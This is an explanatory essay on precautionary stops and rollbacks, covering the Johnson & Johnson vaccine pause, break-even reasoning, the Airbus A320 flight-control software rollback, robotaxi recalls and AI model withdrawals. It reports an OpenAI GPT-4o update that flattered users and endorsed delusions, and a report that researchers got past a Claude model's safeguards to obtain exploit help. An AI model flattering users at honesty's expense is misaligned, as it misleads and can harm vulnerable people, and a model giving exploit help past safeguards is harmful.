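By 23 April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, which doubled the estimated rate to 1.9 per million. Three of the 15 patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) also reported higher rates among some women, with 7 cases per million doses at ages 18 to 49 and nearly 12 per million for women in their thirties.

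Waiting helped because symptoms take a week or two to appear, so some people given the vaccine just before the pause were not yet ill. Ten days was still too short for a full count. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, eventually counted 39 patients who had received the vaccine before the pause. The committee knew of fewer than half of those cases when it made its decision.

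The agencies also used the time to tell doctors how to recognise the disorder and to avoid heparin. That was a sensible reason for a pause, but it is hard to see a benefit in the death figures. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated between its end and the end of August. Oliver and colleagues attribute this to how fast severe brain clots progress. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, add that none of the eight who died had received intravenous heparin, and that half of them died within about a day of reaching hospital. Heparin had not caused the deaths, though the warning may have spared some survivors a worse injury.

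When the pause ended, nobody knew how the vaccine caused clots. Jing Jing Wang of Flinders University and colleagues identified the mechanism nearly five years later in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026). In people with certain variants of one antibody gene, a further mutation can turn an antibody against an adenovirus protein into one that attacks a protein from the patient's own platelets, which sets off clotting. CIDRAP's *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots* reports that developers could now modify or remove the viral protein to make such vaccines safer. The agencies managed without this knowledge in 2021 because millions of doses had been given and they could measure the rate of harm directly, whereas regulators have to guess at the rate after a single air crash.

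### Benefits and risks by age and sex

The committee weighed the clots against the Covid cases that the vaccine would prevent. MacNeil and colleagues give these estimates for every million doses, based on one month of renewed use:

| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | Covid deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
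| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The vaccine was plainly worth having for older people, but the margin was thin for women under 50. If one clotting patient in five died, as in the first 15 cases, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, while the vaccine prevented six. The table also compares the vaccine with no vaccine, but a woman of 35 who could book a Pfizer appointment for the same week had little reason to accept even that small risk.

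The committee nonetheless voted 10–4 to recommend the vaccine for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50. One consideration was that the vaccine needed only one dose, and 68% of the local vaccination programmes in a CDC survey had been directing it to homeless people, who are hard to find a second time. Another was its effect on the epidemic. In the CDC's model, six more months of use in all adults at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 clotting cases. Limiting the vaccine to people over 50 would cause only two cases but prevent no more than 257 deaths. Part of that difference comes from younger recipients infecting fewer other people, so the young women who bore most of the risk would not have received all of the benefit.

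Age and sex also predicted cases less well than they had first seemed to. Women under 50 made up 13 of the first 15 cases, but only 26 of the 54 that the CDC had confirmed among people vaccinated by the end of August. Seventeen of the 54 were men. An order limited to women under 50 would have covered the group at highest risk but missed about half the cases.

The warning also did little to change who took the vaccine. The case rates and dose counts in the two CDC papers imply that women under 50 received about 23% of doses before the pause and about the same share in the four months after it.

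### Lost and postponed doses

Before the pause, clinics were giving about 160,000 doses a day, or 1.6 million in ten days. At the rate investigators eventually found for that period, those doses would have caused about eight clotting cases and one death. In the CDC's model, vaccinating a million people prevented between 60 and 146 Covid deaths over six months. If all 1.6 million people had gone without any vaccine, between 100 and 230 more of them would have died of Covid in that time. If they had all received a different vaccine within a couple of weeks, the pause would have led to very few extra deaths.

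On these figures, if the pause led only about one in a hundred would-be recipients, some 16,000 people, to go unvaccinated, the resulting Covid deaths would equal the clotting death it prevented. Whether the pause was justified therefore depends more on how it affected people's willingness to be vaccinated than on the number of clots.

The pause certainly damaged confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. MacNeil and colleagues cite polling in which willingness to take it fell from 49% to 19%. Researchers disagree about the damage to Covid vaccination in general. In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Kohler (2022) modelled the rollout without the pause and concluded that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June, with as many as 500 additional deaths.

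Vaccinations slowed after mid-April, but they would have slowed anyway because the people keenest on a vaccine had already had one. COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to this and finds no evidence that the pause changed anyone's intentions. The same effect complicates surveys of the unvaccinated, since each willing person who gets a vaccine leaves a more reluctant group behind. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, found that the hesitant share of unvaccinated adults was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling and began to rise when the pause started.

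*Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (Northwestern University, 2021) describes a survey that went back to 1,143 unvaccinated people during the pause and found their attitudes stable, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau surveys and found no significant change in the overall trend, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety.

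Other surveys suggest that some of the worry spread to other vaccines. In *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* (2023), 61% of unvaccinated people who had heard about the clots wanted no vaccine at all, compared with 41% of those who had not. This may simply be because people who distrust vaccines pay more attention to bad news about them. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed unvaccinated adults a CDC page that mentioned "a small number of reports". Asked to guess the number, 69% of one group and 47% of another said 100 or more. About three-quarters of both groups said the pause had not changed their plans about the mRNA vaccines. The sample was not representative, but the agencies could have avoided the misunderstanding about the number by stating that there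 were six reports.

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 with nine that did not. First-dose uptake was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, with a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. The 11 million people in Kohler's thesis are only about 4% of American adults, so the European result is also compatible with a drop in uptake that large.

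Most of the evidence points to a small effect, and Kohler's estimate is probably too high. But no survey of this kind could detect the loss of 16,000 people, so nobody can show that the pause saved lives on balance in its first weeks. Its defenders have to argue partly from its effect on trust over a longer period. *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a PLOS Blogs review of 12 studies, takes this view and argues that regulators less cautious than the public they serve pose a greater long-term threat.

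The review also describes greater harm in South Africa, which paused the same vaccine for two weeks as a large wave of infections was starting and had no other vaccine to give. In the United States, the White House expected no "significant impact" on the wider programme, according to KFF Health News' *How the J&J pause affects the total vaccination effort*.

### Why the United States later restricted the vaccine

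The availability of alternatives also explains why American officials changed their minds. By December 2021 the CDC had linked 54 clotting cases and eight deaths to the vaccine, or 3.8 cases per million doses, twice the April estimate. By then mRNA vaccines had also become easy to get, so the committee compared the two kinds directly. It estimated that vaccinating a million women under 50 would prevent 3,729 hospital admissions over 180 days with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and 4,700 with an mRNA vaccine. The mRNA vaccines could, in rare cases, inflame the heart muscle, but this was usually milder than the clotting. The committee voted 15–0 to recommend mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's.

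In May 2022 the FDA went further and limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not get another vaccine or would refuse one. Farizo and colleagues, writing for the agency, reported 60 cases and nine deaths by then, and a rate slightly below December's. They still judged the vaccine better than none. Rey notes in *A Case of Misdirected Immunity* that the FDA revoked the authorisation in 2023.

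### The break-even probability

The vaccine decision involved three quantities that appear in every precautionary order. Let q be the probability that the fleet shares the defect, L the expected daily loss if it does, and C the daily cost of stopping, including any harm people suffer from losing the product. Continuing costs qL a day on average, and stopping costs C. It is better to stop when

qL > C, or equivalently q > C/L

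The ratio C/L is the break-even probability. An official needs to decide only whether a shared defect is more or less likely than that, not exactly how likely it is.

Suppose one aircraft has crashed and 100 others of the same model are in service. If they share a defect with it, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per day of an accident that would cost $500 million. The chance of an accident somewhere in the fleet is then 1 in 200 each day, so L, the expected daily loss if the defect is shared, is $2.5 million. Grounding the fleet costs $0.5 million a day, which makes the break-even probability of a shared defect 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. If engineers put that probability at 0.3, the expected loss from continued flying is $0.75 million a day. This is more than the cost of grounding, so the fleet should stop flying.

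Now suppose mechanics inspect the fleet and find nothing. The inspection has a 60% chance of catching the defect if it is there, and it never raises a false alarm. The probability that the fleet shares the defect and the inspection misses it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. The probability that the fleet is sound is 0.7. A clean result therefore has a probability of 0.82, and the probability of a shared defect after a clean result is 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15. That is below 0.2, so the fleet can resume flying. The defect may still be there, but the expected loss from flying, about $0.37 million a day, is now less than the cost of staying on the ground.

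A clean result lowers q more when the inspection is better at finding the defect. In this example, an inspection that caught the defect less than about 42% of the time could not justify releasing the fleet, even if it found nothing. The 2010 rig inspections in the Gulf of Mexico, which checked only compliance with existing rules, had this weakness. Repeating a poor inspection helps only if the second could catch what the first missed.

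### The value of waiting for information

The break-even rule treats each day separately, but a stop can also buy time to learn something that improves every later decision. Suppose that the inspection in the example takes ten days and a permanent repair will be ready after 50. The expected costs of four plans are:

| Plan | Expected cost over 50 days |
|---|---|
| Fly throughout, with no inspection | $37.5 million |
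| Stay grounded throughout | $25 million |
| Inspect while flying, then decide | $23.1 million |
| Ground the fleet to inspect, then decide | $20.6 million |

The last plan costs $5 million for the ten days the fleet is grounded. There is an 82% chance that mechanics find no defect and the fleet flies again at reduced risk, and an 18% chance that they find the defect and the fleet stays grounded. The inspection is worth $4.4 million compared with staying grounded throughout.

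A stop to gather information can be justified even when q is below the break-even level. At q = 0.1, flying for 50 days has an expected cost of $12.5 million, while grounding the fleet for ten days to inspect it lowers the expected cost to $10.2 million. But if mechanics could do the same inspection overnight between flights, the expected cost would be only $7.7 million. At low q, then, a stop is worth its cost only if the information can't be obtained without it. The information also has no value if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

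The vaccine pause looks weaker by this standard. Cases among people already vaccinated would have appeared, and doctors could have reported them, whether or not clinics kept vaccinating. The CDC could also have sent doctors the same advice about heparin without a pause. But stopping a vaccine gets attention that a bulletin may not, and two-thirds of the adults in one of Salmon and colleagues' surveys had heard about the pause. An alert, with a recommendation that women under 50 choose another vaccine during the review, would still have been a serious alternative.

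### Where the calculation fails

After one failure, engineers have to estimate q by judgement. Two competent engineers might say 0.1 and 0.4, and the break-even level in the example lies between them. L is often no better known. If the daily accident risk per aircraft were 1 in 200,000, L would be $0.25 million, and stopping would cost more than it saved even if the defect were certain. A formal method such as the FAA's TARAM can organise these guesses but cannot make them reliable. The calculation is most useful when it gives the same answer across the whole plausible range of q and L. When it doesn't, people can at least use it to find which number they disagree about.

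The formula also handles irreversible losses poorly, because it lets an airline's lost revenue offset lost lives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open has a value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out. This usually favours stopping, since an airline can resume flights but cannot undo a crash. Stops can have permanent effects too. UPS retired its MD-11s before the FAA had approved a repair, and a person who gives up on vaccination during a pause may never get vaccinated.

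Officials also worry about their own reputations. In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman argued that a drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine will be publicly blamed, while one who delays a good medicine rarely is, because nobody can name the patients it would have saved. Such a regulator will stop too readily. With aircraft and oil rigs, officials can instead face pressure not to stop. The companies that lose money from a stop are easy to identify and can sue, as Hornbeck did in 2010, while the passengers or workers whom the stop protects do not know who they are. If officials write down q, L and C before the outcome is known, critics can later judge the decision more fairly than they could from the outcome alone.

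### The precautionary principle and its critics

Some people think a serious enough danger should justify action without a calculation of this kind. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, supports this view. In its cautious version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The more demanding version, the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

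The Rio version of the precautionary principle is easy to accept, and critics complain that it has little content. Hardly anyone thinks regulators need certainty before they act, and the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The break-even probability is one way to set that threshold. If the possible harm is a thousand times the harm from stopping, a one in a thousand chance of it is enough to justify a stop.

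Critics of the demanding version of the precautionary principle say that it contradicts itself. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that it forbids every option, because precautions create dangers as well. In the vaccine's case, nobody could prove that either giving it or withholding it was safe. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook others. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that forbidding trial and error deprives a society of the knowledge and wealth that help it cope with accidents.

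Defenders of the precautionary principle have responded by narrowing it. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires that the principle not also forbid the precaution because of the precaution's own dangers. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up by playing safe, and face alternatives whose worst outcomes are unacceptable. The MD-11 grounding fits these conditions fairly well, because it cost money to keep the freighters parked, but flying them might have killed people. The vaccine pause does not, because people could die of Covid while they waited, most of all in South Africa, where no other vaccine was available.

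## Software withdrawn from the Airbus A320, ChatGPT and Cruise robotaxis

An airline can often reinstall an aircraft's earlier software in a few hours, but it cannot go back to an earlier engine pylon. This makes stopping much less disruptive, so by the break-even rule an official needs less evidence to act. Software can also make the shared feature easy to define, because every copy of a version is identical, although the hardware and settings around it may differ. In 2025 Airbus and OpenAI each withdrew an update before they fully understood what had gone wrong. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped its whole fleet in 2023, had to write new software instead.

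### The A320's flight-control computers

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). But four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

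Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The A320 has two, and according to the French notice, the drop probably happened as one took over from the other. Both ran the newest software version, L104. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

A high-energy particle that passes through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and a software update can make a computer worse at coping with such errors. Engineers usually have several computers do the same calculation, so that the correct results outvote a corrupted one, and they may also store critical values three times and compare the copies. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who once wrote landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, suspects that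 L104 added a function that lacked both protections. He acknowledges that this is a guess.

The Sun may not have been responsible. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that researchers at the University of Surrey checked solar conditions around the incident and found the explanation "somewhat puzzling". Cosmic rays from outside the solar system can also flip bits. The source made little difference to the order, because an older software version that tolerates flipped bits does so regardless of what caused them.

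EASA issued an emergency directive on the same day as Airbus's announcement. Operators had to reinstall the previous software version, L103+, on each affected computer, or replace the computer, before the aircraft's next flight. EASA described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident. The FAA followed within hours (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

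About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, or roughly 60% of the A320 family in service. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) required it on older models with the software only if they had upturned wingtips or a system that reduces the load on the wings in gusts. Airbus did not explain this limit, but it warned that a sudden elevator movement could overstress the structure, so the limit probably reflects how much stress each configuration can take.

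The size of the fleet made even a rare fault urgent. At 250 hours a month each, 6,000 aircraft fly 1.5 million hours a month. Suppose the software would cause one catastrophe in 15 million hours. Under EASA's guidance, the operator of a single aircraft would have about nine months to correct a defect that rare, but within one month the whole fleet would reach the guidance's 10% cap on the expected probability of a catastrophe. After one incident, nobody had a good estimate of the real rate, and waiting for one would have left thousands of aircraft exposed to the fault.

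### A weekend of reinstallation

The work took about three hours of labour per aircraft, which the FAA priced at $255, not counting parts or cancelled flights. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled about 90 flights. Avianca, which needed to change 70% of its fleet, stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. On 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

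A320s could fly again once they were fitted with an already approved part. The MD-11 freighters grounded that same month waited half a year because engineers first had to develop an inspection and a repair.

That weekend, Airbus did not have up-to-date information on which software version each aircraft was running, and its alert contained no serial numbers, so airlines had to find out for themselves. One Finnair flight waited on the tarmac while staff checked. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reports that at least one large airline did not have enough data loaders, the portable devices from which mechanics install the software by cable. Some older aircraft could not accept the upload and needed different computers. Airbus first estimated that there were about 1,000 such aircraft, though the number later fell.

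Investigators examined the JetBlue computers at the factory of their maker, Thales. The NTSB's January 2026 report called the software's design only a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, used the same phrase. It kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but let operators install later versions that Airbus approves. EASA's notice about the new directive was firmer, referring to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The weakness in L104 now seems better established than its part in the JetBlue incident.

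Investigators may never be certain whether a particle strike flipped a bit, because a flipped bit leaves no physical mark. Australian investigators had this problem after a Qantas A330 pitched down violently in 2008. They considered a particle strike as the trigger but did not have enough evidence to decide.

Operators who reinstalled L103+ also lost the safety improvements in L104. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists these improvements. One limited how far pilots could raise the nose after a failure had disabled the aircraft's normal protections, which makes a stall less likely. Another prevented a fault that could disable both ailerons during takeoff. In February 2026, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) listed the nose limit on 20% of A320-family aircraft. A far larger share had been running L104, so the rollback had probably removed the limit from most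 of those aircraft.

Returning to L103+ was still the better choice. The nose limit helps only if other systems have already failed and the pilots then pull up too far. Airbus counts only about one significant upset, which can lead to a loss of control, every two years. The JetBlue aircraft, by contrast, had pitched down in calm air with the autopilot on and no other known fault.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

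OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own and its partners' computers, so it needed no mechanics to replace the version everyone was using. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

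Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the sycophancy. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

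On 2 May, after the rollback, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had made the model more flattering in combination. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably added to the flattery because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing how much each change had contributed.

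Before the release, some of the expert testers who try each new OpenAI model by hand had said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

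The A/B test was a particularly poor guide because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like a sycophantic model. Adding more users would only have measured that preference more precisely. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only pre-release evidence relevant to the fault. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good.

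OpenAI had evidence that the restored version was less sycophantic, but weaker evidence that it was safe. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes that it was responsible. Raine died two weeks before the update, so any contribution GPT-4o made came from earlier versions.

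### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. There was no new model to withdraw. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, each with its own supporting software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in this software.

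The first, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers meant for very long documents. It affected few people until a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others were unaffected.

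The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers and could insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and sometimes caused the model to skip the most probable next word. A workaround for a different problem had accidentally hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers exposed it in August when they removed the workaround, thinking they had solved the problem it was meant for.

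Diagnosis took weeks because each fault produced different symptoms, on different hardware and at different rates. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. According to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found all three causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September.

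An order that stopped Sonnet 4 by name would have blocked the requests that were routed correctly, which were 84% of the total even in the worst hour, and would have missed other Claude models that had some of the same faults. Restoring an older model would not have helped if it ran on the same servers. In an AI service, the feature that failures share may be a combination of model, hardware, compiler and settings, and perhaps only the operator knows which users had which combination.

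Outsiders can still see that something is wrong, as users did in this case and in OpenAI's, but the company has to take their reports seriously. When Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, about its programming tool Claude Code, some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that the company's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

### Cruise's driverless cars

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after some side impacts instead of staying where it was.

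California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars unsafe for public use. It also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials said they had not seen video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had played them the whole video. According to a review Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging.

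California could stop the cars only in California, but Cruise used the same software in Texas and Arizona. Two days later the company halted driverless operations throughout the United States. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, choosing an update that would keep them still after a collision of this kind. Rolling back to an earlier version would have worked only if that version handled such a collision correctly.

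In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such event over that distance was about 40% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. The estimate was therefore possible, but the one event that had happened gave little support to the lower rate.

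California kept the suspension in place after Cruise corrected the software, because the state also doubted what Cruise had told it. A regulator that relies on a company for evidence cannot easily accept the company's assurance that a fault is fixed. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

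Since then US regulators have generally let robotaxis keep driving while their makers correct the software. Federal law requires a manufacturer to report and remedy a safety defect, and a software update that does so counts as a recall even if the cars don't have to be taken to a garage. In May 2025 Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit chains and gates. It had finished installing the corrected software in December 2024, so the recall put a completed repair on the public record and took no cars off the road.

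Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, voluntarily stopped its driverless cars after one collided with another vehicle in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. It changed how the software predicts other drivers' movements and recalled 270 vehicles.

Waymo cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo updated the software in more than 3,000 cars in November and recalled them in December. Officials at the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded more violations after the update. They had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, but the company declined. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. That month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA again investigated without stopping the fleet.

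Waymo's best defence is its published figures, which show far fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers cause. If the figures are right, a full stop would put passengers into more dangerous cars, but the district asked only for a restriction in one city for a few hours each school day. That restriction would have been a small burden and would have protected children from a fault that Waymo had already tried and failed to correct.

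### What a rollback needs

Rolling back software requires a saved earlier version and whatever that version needs to run. For an aircraft computer, that means an approved program and a compatible machine. For an AI model, it includes the trained model, its system prompt, any filters around it and the code that serves it. If no earlier version is acceptable, the remaining option is to take the system offline, as happened to two Claude models in 2026 under a US order.

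Anyone who orders a return to an earlier version also needs evidence that it is safe, and its age alone is weak evidence. L103+ had a service record in the same aircraft, and Airbus's analysis had found that the weakness was limited to L104. OpenAI knew mainly that fewer people had complained about the previous version of GPT-4o.

The rest of the system must also work with the old version. That includes procedures, so EASA's 2026 directive also required airlines to amend their flight manuals. The trading firm Knight Capital overlooked this need for compatibility in August 2012. Its technicians had installed new code on seven of eight servers, and the eighth began sending unwanted share orders through an obsolete function. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, this made matters worse, because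 incoming orders then triggered the obsolete function on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

A rollback can also destroy the evidence that would explain the failure. JetBlue's computers reached investigators intact because mechanics had removed them before the order. For the other aircraft, Airbus's instructions marked the inspection step as not applicable and asked airlines to report that they had done the work. By contrast, the FAA's 2005 Mallard order required owners to report their inspection results even if they found nothing. Some flight computers, including those in the A380 landing-gear system that Daniels worked on, count the corrupted values they detect. If the ELACs keep a similar count, collecting it from a few hundred aircraft before the upload could have shown how often L104 encountered corrupted data.

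An AI company can usually avoid this loss, because it can copy the faulty version and its settings before withdrawing them. It must also keep examples of the conversations that went wrong, as far as its privacy rules allow, because a saved model is of limited use to investigators who cannot recreate the conditions in which it failed. Anthropic's faults, for example, depended on which server answered.

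## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and the company responded by switching them off worldwide. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past one model's safeguards and obtain help with finding and exploiting software flaws. Unlike the aircraft and phones in earlier cases, the models had not been in an accident, and neither the government nor Anthropic reported that anyone had used the weakness in an attack.

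Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Getting around such safeguards is called jailbreaking.

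### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already tense before the June order. The government had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the firm concerned without needing the threat.

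Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. On Thursday Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what Amazon's researchers had found. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models.

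On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to the company, at 1 pm they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by then. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

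### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not order a shutdown. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The requirement therefore applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees unless they were US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

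Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest where someone is, but not what passport they hold. Because the order took effect at once, the company could be sure of obeying it only by suspending access for everyone. Lutnick's licensing rule therefore worked as a stop order. The MD-11 inspection order of 2025 had done the same because nobody had designed the inspection it required.

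With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept some American customers online by asking employers to vouch for their staff. Two weeks after the order, the government itself restored access to Mythos 5 organisation by organisation.

### Comparison with an airworthiness directive

The FAA can also act within days and before it knows a cause, but its directives give operators much more to work with:

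| | FAA airworthiness directive | Commerce letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Published findings about the unsafe condition | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without specific facts |
| Shared feature | The same type design | Two named models, with no explanation of why only those |
| Required inspection | Usually a specified check or repair | None |
| Exit criterion | Completion of the work, or a replacement directive | "Until further notice" |
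| Means of challenge | Alternative method of compliance, or review by a court | Licence application, or a lawsuit with an uncertain legal basis |

The order's most serious gap was its lack of facts, which partly explains the other gaps. In 2005 the FAA did not know why a Mallard seaplane had lost its wing, but it published what investigators had seen and told owners where to look for cracks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could still have given the evidence to Anthropic, which had to fix the weakness.

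On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the factual basis for the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

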